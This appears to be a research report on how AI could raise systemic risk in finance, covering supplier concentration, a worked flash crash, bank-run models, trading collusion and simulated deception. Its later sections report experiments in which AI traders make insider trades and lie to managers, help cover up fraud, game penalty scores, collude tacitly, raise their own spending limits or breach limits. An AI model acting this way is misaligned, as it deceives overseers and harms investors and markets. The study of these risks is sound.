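Outside suppliers provide more than half of the AI systems that British financial firms rate as highly material, so concentration among those suppliers matters for the whole market. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues wrote the fullest European analysis, a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, and summarise it in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2026). The report starts with five long-known sources of systemic risk: funding illiquid assets with money that can be withdrawn quickly, exposure to the same shocks, dense connections between firms, services without substitutes, and leverage. It then examines which features of AI would make each one worse.

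When many banks rely on the same AI supplier, they are connected even if they never lend to one another. Because there are few rival suppliers and switching is expensive, banks may be unable to replace a failed supplier quickly. The supplier may also fall outside financial regulation and care less about financial stability than a supervisor would. A court ruling on copyright or private data could also make a supplier's model unusable, even if the model still works. Regulators have begun to oversee some critical suppliers directly.

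Some evidence from real markets suggests that a supplier's failure could affect trading. Hansen and Lee cite a 2025 study in which Cheng and colleagues used ChatGPT outages to show that investors relied on it enough to affect trading decisions and market outcomes. The outages were temporary, and investors could still trade without ChatGPT. A bank whose payments or risk controls depended on the same service would have fewer options.

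Cecchetti and colleagues treat firms' use of uniform models as a separate problem and compare it to lenders' reliance on a few credit-scoring models. They add that discovering a shared flaw can cause damage before the flaw itself does. AI models have few examples of extreme events to learn from, so many firms may underestimate the same danger. When news reveals the mistake, they may all try to exit the same positions at once, even if the extreme event never happens. Faster systems would leave less time to intervene.

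The committee's table of AI features also includes "self-aware AI, loss of control", listed as something that might or might not arise. This is an unusual entry for a report on financial stability, but the committee still treats it as a source of systemic risk, with hidden common exposures and a reduced ability to develop substitutes as the consequences. The analysis is based on expert judgement rather than measurement, and the committee thinks adjusting existing regulation would probably be enough to keep the financial system resilient.

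### Could firms' own data and instructions keep them apart?

The main counter-argument is that firms will use these models differently. Each has its own customers, data, prompts and mandate (the instructions on what it may invest in and how much risk it may take). A pension fund and a short-term trader can read the same forecast and make different trades. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI's reliance on private information could make reactions to news more varied and so reduce market correlation.

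Experiments support part of this. When Hansen and Lee asked the models to play different characters, such as a professional trader or an automated investment adviser, the share of decisions that followed the private signal ranged from 54% to 90%. In the forecasting experiment, the errors of agents told to bet against the truth were negatively correlated (−0.33) with those of honest agents. Different goals can therefore lead agents to make different errors, although no firm would tell its agents to bet against the truth.

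Markets can also make firms' choices diverge. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated a freight market in which prices, capacity and ratings respond to what AI agents do. The agents' choices were extremely similar on the first day, but whether they stayed similar depended on the market's institutions rather than on the models. Financial markets often discourage firms from making the same trade, because heavy buying raises the price and deters the next buyer. In a fire sale, though, falling prices lead to more selling.

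The counter-argument is therefore stronger for ordinary days than for crises. Firms' mandates differ most when the firms are all trying to make money. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that on one day in a thousand, firms are trying to survive instead. On that day, many will want to sell the same assets. Similar instructions can also undo the benefit of different data, since most trading firms would tell their agents to maximise profit within some limit on losses.

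Firms' systems would also have to differ a lot to remove the problem. If firms' own data and mandates cut the correlation between their systems' errors to 0.1, the average error of 100 systems would still have about eleven times the variance it would have if the errors were independent. The correlation matters less while firms keep advanced AI out of their core lending and trading decisions, as the Bank of England found they mostly did in 2026. None of these experiments measures the correlation between the systems that banks and funds actually run, and a supervisor would need comparable data from many firms at once to measure it.

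## Would AI make crashes and bank runs faster?

When many firms make the same mistake, the damage depends partly on how long people have to notice and step in. AI would probably shorten that time, both in markets and at banks. Whether it would also make crises more frequent is less certain, and depends partly on what exchanges and central banks have prepared. The research and warnings on this question are about systemic risk, not human extinction.

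### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Computers produced a very fast crash well before banks and funds had today's AI. The main account of it is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and securities markets.

Investors were nervous that day even before the crash. Preliminary slides from the SEC (2010) show the price of gold rising and the yield on US government bonds falling, both common signs that investors want safety. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the fund was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the fund's program was set to sell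 at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale, the fund had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales. About ten minutes later they began selling hard to get rid of the contracts they had built up, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010). Much of this trading was with one another. It raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the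 9% rule, that trading alone would have let the fund's program sell about 2,430 more contracts in the next minute, about twelve times the high-frequency traders' net purchases.

Other programs spread the fall to shares, as firms that profit from small price gaps bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. The E-mini lost more than 5% in about four and a half minutes, according to the official report, as excerpted by Mother Jones (2010). Since 2:32, long-term sellers had sold over 80,000 contracts net, while long-term buyers had bought only about 50,000. The fund's program accounted for about 35,000 of those sales, so other sellers also added to the pressure. By 2:45:28, unfilled buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

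At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades, according to IFM (2011), a training institute for the futures industry. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. The pause gave buyers time to come back, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

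The five-second pause did not cover individual shares. Many firms that normally quote prices for them had withdrawn, and a few shares briefly traded for a penny. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points before partly recovering to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The official findings did not settle what caused the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large E-mini orders that he never meant to carry out, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to spoofing, as this practice is called, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

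The fund's program based its selling on a single number and ignored collapsing prices. A more capable system might have stopped selling, so the crash is poor evidence that AI would make markets worse. It is much better evidence that even simple programs can use up a market's buyers within minutes, and that a short automatic pause can bring buyers back.

### A bank run at two speeds

A bank run has a similar feedback loop, but there is no exchange to pause it. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. It has 30 in cash and loans that will bring in 80 if it keeps them, but only 40 in a forced sale. If nobody panics, the bank can repay everyone and have 10 left over.

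The bank pays the first 30 in withdrawals out of cash, which does no harm. After that, it has to give up 2 in future loan repayments for every 1 it pays out.

| Withdrawn so far | Cash left | Loans left, if held | Still owed to depositors | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 80 | 100 | +10 |
| 30 | 0 | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | −30 |

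The bank can repay everyone until depositors have withdrawn 40. Beyond that point, anyone who keeps their money in the bank risks a loss even if every borrower repays in full, so a perfectly informed depositor should withdraw too. Once withdrawals reach 70, the bank has nothing left to repay the last 30.

At one unit an hour, the bank reaches 40 units after 40 hours. If it pays out only during an eight-hour working day, that takes five working days, and its managers have four nights to look for a loan or a buyer. At one unit a minute, it reaches 40 units in 40 minutes, even though the loans it has made are just as good.

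On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning. By comparison, Washington Mutual's customers withdrew $16.7 billion over ten days in September 2008.

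If the bank in the example had a run like Silicon Valley Bank's, withdrawals would be about 25 units on the first day and 60 on the second, so the total would pass 40 about a quarter of the way through day two. Phone banking and social media considerably sped up the withdrawals at Silicon Valley Bank, according to *Bankansturm in Minuten?* from the German cryptocurrency news site BTC-Echo. But people still had to decide to withdraw, and they needed time to hear the news and act.

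### Danielsson and Uthemann's model of a crisis

Depositors can have good reason to withdraw their money from a sound bank if they expect others to do so. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model this mathematically and ask how AI changes it. In the May 2025 revision, the players are AI and human traders who must each choose whether to run or stay. The same reasoning applies to depositors.

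The system's resilience, θ (theta), is the share of players who can leave without causing a crisis. For the bank above, θ is 0.4. A player who leaves gets 0. A player who stays pays a cost c and receives b if there is no crisis. If c is 1 and b is 2, a player who stays gains 1 if the bank survives and loses 1 if it fails, so staying is worthwhile only if the bank is more likely to survive than fail.

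If everyone knew θ exactly, either everyone could stay and the bank would survive, or everyone could run and it would fail. In both cases, no single player would have done better by choosing differently. The model settles which outcome occurs by giving each player a slightly different private estimate of θ. A depositor about to run cannot tell whether most others are more or less worried than she is, so she treats every share of runners from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance that fewer than 40% run is then 40%, which is below one half, so she runs. In general, a crisis happens whenever θ is below c/b, which here is 0.5.

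So far every attempt to leave has succeeded. Danielsson and Uthemann then assume that AI always gets out but that humans, who are slower, succeed only with probability p. If p is 0.6 and all the depositors are human, two-thirds of them can try to leave before 40% of the deposits have gone. The chance that fewer than two-thirds try is 67%, so staying is now the better choice and the bank survives. If a share µ of the players are AI systems, the threshold below which a crisis happens is:

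θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − µ)p + µ]

With these numbers, the threshold is 0.3 without AI, 0.4 when half the players are AI systems and 0.5 when all of them are. The bank in the example is therefore safe when all the players are human, because humans react slowly. It fails once AI systems make up more than half of the players, even though its loans are as good as before.

AI could also affect a crisis by changing the information players have. More precise private estimates do not move the threshold, but they make it more likely that nearly all players run or nearly none do, because fewer misjudge which side of the threshold they are on. If AI systems rely heavily on the same public data, they can all react to it together without communicating, and the same bank could again either survive or suffer a run. That data might also be false. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that even a small, coordinated piece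 of misinformation could shift beliefs enough to start a run.

The model cannot predict whether a crisis would take minutes or days, because each player decides only once and speed is represented only by the chance of getting out. Its main result also follows closely from the assumption that AI gets out more reliably than people do. Danielsson and Uthemann did not estimate p or µ from data, so the formula explains why faster withdrawals could make a bank more fragile but not how much more fragile banks are today.

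### Barr's warning about customers' agents

The most prominent warning that AI could speed up bank runs comes from *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (Barr, 2026), which the Federal Reserve governor gave in Milan on 16 November. Until now, a customer has had to order each transfer. An AI agent could notice that another account pays more interest, or that a bank looks unstable, and move the money at once. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports Barr's argument that if many customers used similar agents, runs could develop within minutes, before banks could manage their cash or regulators could intervene.

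Barr also said that large banks were already finding AI assistants that tried to act in customers' accounts when the bank could not confirm that the customer had agreed. He did not name the banks or say how often this happened. The attempts show that people or fraudsters are trying to use agents for banking, but they are not evidence of a run. Barr was speaking for himself, not the Federal Reserve, and said he was optimistic about AI in the long term.

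He asked for strict authentication, explicit consent for each action, technical limits on what agents can do, and rules that make them respect laws and values. Consent for each action would guard against fraud and restore some human delay to a run. Technical limits may be less dependable. BTC-Echo reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on digital wallets without human approval.

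Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that Meta's Muse or any other agent will soon sweep consumers' deposits out of their banks. That inertia is strong enough that customers keep about $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn them nothing at JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). But inertia is much less reassuring once customers have agents, because an agent can compare rates every day at no effort to its owner. Paying 3% on that money would cost the three banks $48 billion a year, so they could lose a lot of income even without a run.

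Companies' agents may matter more than households', since companies often keep balances well above the limit for deposit insurance. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, has warned that companies' treasury agents could herd if they run on similar models and pursue similar goals, according to PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026). So far, only 5% of finance teams use agents to manage cash flow, according to PYMNTS's *PayPal Tracks $53 Billion in Treasury Cash With an AI Agent*, although 80% use generative AI for it in some form.

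### Trading halts, deposit insurance and emergency lending

After 2010, US regulators introduced limits that stop a share from trading too far from its recent price. Separate market-wide halts paused US share trading four times in March 2020. But halts can backfire if traders expect them. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day if prices fell 7%. On 7 January, prices hit that limit within half an hour of the opening, probably in part because investors hurried to sell before the market shut. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

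Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to anticipate halts better than earlier trading programs did. They report no experiment testing this, but the Chinese case suggests that human traders can already anticipate them.

Bank runs have paused on nights and weekends rather than through trading halts, and payment systems that run around the clock take some of that time away. A bank could delay large transfers requested by AI agents, but customers who expect a delay may withdraw their money earlier. In March 2020, investors withdrew faster from US money-market funds that were close to being allowed to restrict withdrawals. The SEC removed the funds' power to impose those restrictions in 2023.

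Deposit insurance removes the reason to run. In the United States, it covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. If insurance covered 60 of the 100 depositors in the worked example and those 60 stayed, at most 40 could leave, and the bank could repay everyone. Silicon Valley Bank had little of this protection because about 94% of its deposits were above the limit.

Deposit insurance doesn't stop agents from moving money to earn more interest. If insured customers withdrew 50 units for that reason, the bank would have to make the same forced sales as in a panic. A bank can usually slow these withdrawals by raising its own rate, though this reduces its profits.

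Some businesses outside banking have no deposit insurance. According to an interview in Banking Dive, runs can also hit some insurers and the issuers of stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency. AI systems already make payments with these tokens. BTC-Echo cites a count of more than 138 million AI-triggered transactions through one payment protocol, though most were for tiny sums.

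Central bank lending is the brake that depends most on speed. Suppose the central bank will lend the example bank 90% of what its loans will bring in. If the central bank lends before any forced sale, the bank has 72 to add to its 30 in cash, which is enough to pay out every deposit. If the central bank lends only after withdrawals reach 33, the remaining loans will bring in 74, so the bank can borrow 66.6, which is less than the 67 it still owes depositors. The central bank therefore has about 33 hours to act in the slow run and 33 minutes in the fast one.

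A quick response can also make a run less likely to start. Depositors who are sure that the loan will arrive in time have no reason to withdraw their money, so the bank may never need the loan. If they expect it to arrive late, each has a reason to withdraw before the others. Danielsson and Uthemann argue for central bank lending that starts automatically, although their equations do not include the authorities. If AI systems know that the central bank will step in once prices have fallen by a certain amount, they have no reason to adopt strategies that make money only if prices fall further.

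Central banks usually prefer to decide case by case whether to lend, partly because firms that count on a rescue may take more risk. An automatic scheme could also lend to a bank whose loans really are bad. Central banks can avoid much of the delay and still decide case by case if banks agree beforehand which assets they will pledge and test the process. Silicon Valley Bank had not made adequate arrangements of this kind and could not borrow enough from the Federal Reserve in time.

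### Could better-informed machines calm markets?

Faster and better-informed traders could also stop a panic early. If a false rumour pushes down a sound bank's share price, a system that can check the bank's accounts within seconds may buy shares while people are still worrying. Danielsson and Uthemann accept much of this and expect AI to reduce day-to-day price swings. They cite 2011 research that found algorithmic trading generally makes it easier to buy and sell in normal conditions. They also cite a 2018 study in which high-frequency traders struggled to keep trading easy when several assets suffered shocks at once.

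Their model has the same split. With more precise private information, fewer players leave by mistake when resilience is above the crisis threshold, and fewer stay by mistake when it is below, which makes the run more complete. The threshold itself does not move, so in the model better private information does not make a crisis any less likely.

AI systems may also be least well informed during a crisis. They have few past crises to learn from, and they cannot learn from old data how the authorities will respond, because officials often keep their plans vague and may not know what they will do. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has warned that AI "could amplify volatility" when markets are under stress, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

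Calm markets can also encourage traders to borrow more. Lenders ask traders for margin, a deposit that protects the lender if prices move. If an AI system sets margins too low after a long quiet period, traders can take larger positions with the same money. They then have more to sell when prices fall, and lenders have less protection against losses.

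## Do AI trading systems collude, deceive or exceed their instructions?

In simulations, AI trading systems have colluded, deceived and exceeded their instructions. Simple learning programs have earned the profits of a cartel without any agreement, and language models have traded on inside information and lied about it. The evidence is thinner for the newest models than for older ones, and none of it comes from a real financial market. These experiments concern systems that reach their owner's target in ways the owner or the law would not accept. Crashes and bank runs are a separate problem, because they can happen even when every AI system does what its owner wants.

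### Why "maximise profit within the law" is hard to specify

A program that learns to trade needs a score to maximise. Legality is harder to score than profit, because much of market law depends on what the trader meant to do. A trader who places a large order and cancels it a second later has done nothing wrong if she changed her mind. If she never meant to trade, she has committed spoofing, the offence Navinder Sarao admitted. The two orders can look identical in the exchange's records. A program that tries thousands of order patterns and keeps the profitable ones could learn something like spoofing without any intention a court would recognise.

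A firm could subtract penalties from the score. Suppose a forbidden trade earns £100, the penalty is £500, and the firm's checks catch one such trade in ten. The average penalty is then £50, so a program that maximises its score will make the trade. A penalty above £1,000 would deter it, as long as the checks still catch one in ten. If the program finds a version of the trade that the checks catch only one time in twenty, the penalty has to exceed £2,000. Scoring the program this way therefore rewards it for making forbidden trades that are harder to catch.

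The AI program EURISKO won a wargame by sinking its own ships, and later systems have found similar loopholes. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) notes that learning agents often maximise their stated reward in ways their designers did not foresee.

A firm can try to avoid this problem by using a language model, which can be given the rule in plain English without a definition of insider trading. But the same instructions usually contain a profit target, and their wording alone cannot guarantee that the model will follow the rule when the two conflict.

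### How learning programs can share a profit without agreeing to

Traders who know the same good news about a share can earn more if they all buy less of it. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth £24 more than its price, and that each share either of them buys raises the price by £1.

| | Lots bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 8 and 8 | £16 | £64 each |
| Both hold back | 6 and 6 | £12 | £72 each |
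| One cheats | 9 and 6 | £15 | £81 for the cheat, £54 for the other |

Each trader gains £8 if both hold back, but each could gain another £9 by cheating. A cartel therefore needs a way to punish cheats. If both traders return to competing for two rounds after anyone cheats, the cheat gains £9 once and loses £8 twice, so cheating loses money overall. Other investors bear the cost because they sell too cheaply, and the price moves only halfway to the share's true value instead of two-thirds of the way.

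Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether programs could learn this restraint on their own. Their simulated market has two informed traders, noise traders who buy and sell at random, a group of investors who respond to the price but not to news, and a market maker who sets the price. The informed traders are programs that use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, to learn by trial and error which actions earn most. Each program keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for 15 order sizes in every situation it can meet. At first it often picks an order at random, but later it nearly always picks the one with the highest estimate. Its only inputs are the asset's current and previous values and the last price, and it cannot send messages.

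The programs learned to punish when there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, because the price then showed fairly clearly how much the informed traders had bought. The researchers forced one program to trade heavily for a single round, and it made extra money at the other's expense. In the next round both programs traded heavily, which cut their profits, and the reaction then faded. Average profits were about 10% above the competitive level, which is roughly three-quarters of the gain a perfect cartel would make. In the example above, that would be about £70 each.

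This takes no communication or intent, and neither program works out what the other is doing. After an ordinary price, each program's table favours a modest order, because large orders tend to be followed by a bad round. After an extreme price, the table favours a larger order. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit vanished, which is good evidence that each program's response to that price had been deterring the other from placing large orders.

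The programs also earned more than competitive profits when random trading was heavy, or when few investors ignored news, but for a different reason. A large order loses a lot of money if random buying pushes up the price at the same moment. The program then lowers its estimate of how profitable that order size is and stops using it, so it gets no further results that could correct the estimate. After a lucky large order, it keeps using that size, and later results correct the overestimate. Both programs therefore drift towards small orders. When the researchers forced one program to trade heavily in this setting, the other did not react. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

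Profits from a shared learning bias should be easier to compete away than profits that depend on punishment, since a trader with a better algorithm could trade more. Dou and colleagues doubt that anyone would upgrade, because rivals would follow and everybody's profits would shrink. This seems to overestimate the patience of trading firms, which spend heavily to beat one another's software. All the programs in the main experiments used the same algorithm and settings. The researchers think this similarity helps both kinds of collusion, though neither strictly needs it.

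In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) argues that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent. He is right about ordinary usage, but economists usually look at whether traders punish anyone who stops cooperating. By that test, the first result is collusion and the second is not. Whichever word is used, competition law that targets agreements between people may not cover programs that never made one.

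Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in *AI and Central Banking* (2025) that profit-maximising algorithms might produce tacit collusion, market manipulation or even systemic risk. The simulations support the warning about collusion much better than the one about systemic risk. They show other investors losing money and markets becoming less liquid, but they contain no banks, borrowing or crises.

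### Do language-model traders collude?

High profits alone cannot show whether traders are colluding, because a trader may hold back for reasons that have nothing to do with its rivals. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, therefore tested directly for punishment. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to stop holding back for a round, and kept all the random draws the same. If the rival then traded more heavily in the copy than in the original, it was punishing that trader. The test detected punishment by models that they had told to punish.

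No language-model trader punished without such an instruction, and none of those trading from a prompt alone earned more than the competitive profit. GPT-5.5, the most recent OpenAI model in the study, traded almost exactly at the competitive level. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel, it scored 0.04 in a market with little random trading and 0.01 in a market with a lot. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, scored −5.10 and 1.37 in the same markets. It looked extremely competitive in the first and more restrained than a cartel in the second, mainly because it barely adjusted its orders to the size of the market.

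Training also produced trading that only looked like collusion. A still smaller model, trained by reinforcement learning against copies of itself, learned to set its order size to the exact number its prompt gave as the asset's value. In one market this earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would earn. But the model placed the same orders when it traded alone, with no other trader to collude with.

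*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language-model traders approached the competitive price less reliably than markets of people did. A price far from that level may therefore reflect poor trading rather than collusion.

Collusion looks more plausible when models set prices for goods than when they trade. In a simulated market with two sellers, GPT-5.2 fully matched a rival's 10% price cut, which makes undercutting less attractive, but prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu also trained a small model against a seller that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to copy the cuts. When two copies then competed, they kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs, although nobody had trained the model to run a cartel. If competing firms used the same model, its habit of matching cuts could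 keep prices high by accident, though the enforcement in these runs was fragile.

The models' messages were a poor guide to their behavior. When Qwen3-8B traders could send one message a round, about four-fifths of the messages proposed acting together, but no trader threatened or punished a rival. A compliance officer who read only the messages would have wrongly suspected a cartel.

These results weaken the claim that language models readily collude in trading, but the study covers two simple markets and mostly small models. Among the most capable systems, it tested only OpenAI's, and it did not test agents with tools. Tran and Yu warn against reading their findings as evidence that deployed trading systems are safe.

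### The simulated insider trader

In the best-known experiment on deception in finance, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a fictional firm that was under pressure to perform. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading when it received a tip about a coming merger. In most runs it bought the shares, and it then usually told its manager that the decision was based on public information, though nobody had instructed it to lie. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that changing the instructions from permissive or profit-seeking to strongly disapproving substantially changed how often the model traded.

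GPT-4 is now several generations old. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), Onyame, Zhou and colleagues reran the scenario with seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. In some runs, one agent did everything. In others, three agents divided the work: one gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one made the trade and reported to management. The researchers varied the instructions from ethical to ruthless and the pressure from mild to severe, with 100 runs for each combination. They also retrained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading.

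| Share of all runs | One agent | Team of three | Team after honesty training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the insider trade | 35.4% | 68.2% | 37% |
| Made the trade, hid the reason and kept hiding it when questioned | 31.0% | 62.2% | 30% |

Teams made the illegal trade almost twice as often as single agents. Among those that traded, 91% of teams and 88% of single agents went on lying, so the teams' extra deception came almost entirely from their extra illegal trades. Banks split jobs among several people as a standard control against fraud, but in this experiment splitting the job among several agents increased both illegal trading and deception.

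The most severe pressure was a threat to the organisation, which the paper calls "existential" in a sense unrelated to human extinction. Under this pressure, teams with ethical instructions still traded and kept up the deception in 80% of runs. A more elaborate form of honesty training, in which a smaller honest model corrected a larger one word by word, reduced this to 3%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one scenario, and another AI model judged which answers were deceptive.

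All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The closest evidence on newer models comes from outside trading. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits and then to help cover up fraud and violence. Twelve complied in at least half of the experiments, and seven did so systematically. Four resisted, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the behaviour is not inevitable. But GPT-5.2 was also the model that matched its rival's price cuts, so training a model to refuse obvious crimes may do little to prevent conduct that does not look like a crime.

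### Do the prompts invite the behaviour?

Shkolnikov argues that the 2023 experiment shows less than many people think. The prompt supplied the character, the pressure and the goal, and GPT-4 continued the story. A person who reads out a misleading script can deceive a listener without having come up with the deception. He adds that a system that tossed one coin to decide whether to trade and another to decide whether to admit it would look deceitful a quarter of the time. A better test is whether a model prefers the false answer specifically when it brings an advantage. In his experiments with two families of open-weight models, some apparent deception did not come from such a preference, but in other tests, what the listener knew did affect the model's preference for misleading answers.

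The insider-trading experiments are fairly good evidence that an agent might break the rules under pressure, but weak evidence that it has aims of its own. Whether the goal came from the model or the prompt matters a great deal for existential risk, because that worry usually concerns systems with persistent aims that their developers did not intend. It hardly matters to a bank, since banks also give their systems roles and profit targets, and a false report to a manager does the same damage either way.

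The pressure in these experiments is often crude. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers received a message from a fictional chief executive threatening to decommission them unless they kept up their profit margins. Few real managers write such prompts. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied pressure that arose during the simulation itself and found no clear sign that agents with falling revenue misled others more. But its estimate of their odds of misleading others ranged from about a quarter to two and a half times those of other agents, so a large effect in either direction remains possible.

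### Are simulated markets too simple?

Collusion is harder to sustain in real markets, which have many traders, many assets and constantly changing conditions. With five traders in the earlier example instead of two, a trader that cheated would raise its profit by 80% instead of 12.5%. Dou and colleagues likewise found that collusion weakens as the number of informed traders grows. It is therefore most plausible in markets where only a few firms have the relevant information. Markets with many traders can still be unsafe, because agents that run on the same model may share errors (*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, 2026).

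Learning speed is another obstacle. The programs in Dou and colleagues' simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds for their strategies to stabilize. At one round a second, day and night, that is between eight months and about 1,600 years. Newer algorithms are much faster. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that programs setting prices for goods could learn to collude within 50,000 rounds, or about 14 hours at the same pace. In 36% of his simulations, the programs had learned to punish a one-round price cut enough to make it unprofitable. His market was simpler than a stock exchange and had no random trading, so trading programs would probably need longer.

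### Rogue traders and desk limits

On 29 October 2025, Canadian authorities brought together more than 50 experts from finance, government and universities to discuss AI and financial stability. *FIFAI II*, published by Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, reports that 44% of participants named autonomous AI that influences markets as a significant source of AI-related systemic risk. This was the most common answer, followed by dependence on a few suppliers (32%) and feedback loops between AI systems (30%). Participants could choose two answers, and the 44% probably represents only a couple of dozen people. The poll measured how widely these experts shared a concern, so it can't show how likely the danger is.

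Participants compared AI agents to rogue traders, employees who secretly take positions their bank has not authorised, and suggested similar controls for agents. The comparison is useful because banks have long experience with rogue traders. They limit the size of a trading desk's positions and losses, have staff outside the desk check its trades, and use surveillance software to detect suspicious patterns. Blocking any order above an agent's limit keeps the agent within it, whatever the agent writes in its reports. Few British firms let agents execute trades.

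These controls work only if they are outside the AI system. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined 15 academic designs for language-model traders, seven of which had public code. None of the seven enforced a loss limit or position limit outside the language model. A regulated bank would have to add such limits before using one of these designs, but an individual who copies the code might not.

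Desk limits are much less effective against collusion. They prevent excessive trading, but colluding traders trade less than they would if they were competing, so a colluding program could stay within all its limits. It would also leave no incriminating messages. A keynote speaker at the Canadian workshop warned that AI systems may exploit loopholes in how their objectives are defined, and that relying on existing rules about intent would not be responsible.

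Supervisors could instead adapt Tran and Yu's test by copying firms' trading systems into a simulated market and forcing one to deviate from the others' behaviour. They would need access to several firms' systems and a realistic enough simulation. Insider trading might be easier to catch, because an agent's inputs can be logged in full. Investigators could then see that the tip arrived before the order, which is often hard to establish when people pass on tips by word of mouth.

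### Has it happened in a real market?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of AI systems learning to collude in a real financial market, or of a language-model trader using inside information and hiding it. Dou and colleagues cite Gary Gensler's remark that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but this is an assertion rather than a documented case. AI agents did exceed their instructions outside finance in 2026, most notably in the Hugging Face breach.

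The behaviour of people and of pricing software provides closer parallels. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. Real financial markets can therefore sustain this kind of restraint, at least among people who deal with one another every day. In 2024 Stephanie Assad and colleagues reported that petrol stations in Germany earned higher margins after they and their local rivals had apparently adopted pricing algorithms. No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred this from the pattern of price changes.

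Anyone looking for the same thing in financial markets would face a similar problem. Exchanges record orders, but outsiders usually can't tell which algorithm placed them or what it would have done if a rival had traded more. The lack of documented cases is some reassurance about crude misconduct, such as an agent breaching its limits, because a firm's own records should reveal it. It is much weaker evidence that no programs have learned to limit their trading together.

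## Could AI-enabled cyberattacks bring down the financial system?

A large enough cyberattack could cause a systemic crisis, although none has yet. In July 2026 the Bank of England called cyber risk "the most immediate concern" from rapidly advancing frontier AI, ahead of AI agents in payments and trading. Unlike collusion between trading programs, attacks that appear to involve AI have already hit real firms. The evidence concerns systemic risk, and only the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also bears on existential risk.

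### From a failed supplier to a run

Banks pay one another all day, and each relies on incoming payments to make its outgoing ones. The bank in the earlier example of a run owes depositors 100. It has 30 in cash and loans that will bring in 80, or 40 in a forced sale. Suppose it must also pay other banks 50 today and expects to receive 50 from them. Then a cyberattack disables a supplier that the other banks use to send payments, so the incoming 50 does not arrive.

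| | Cash | Due from other banks | Loans, if held | Owed | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 30 | 50 | 80 | 150 | +10 |
| After paying 30 from cash | 0 | 50 | 80 | 120 | +10 |
| After selling loans to pay the other 20 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 100 | −10 |

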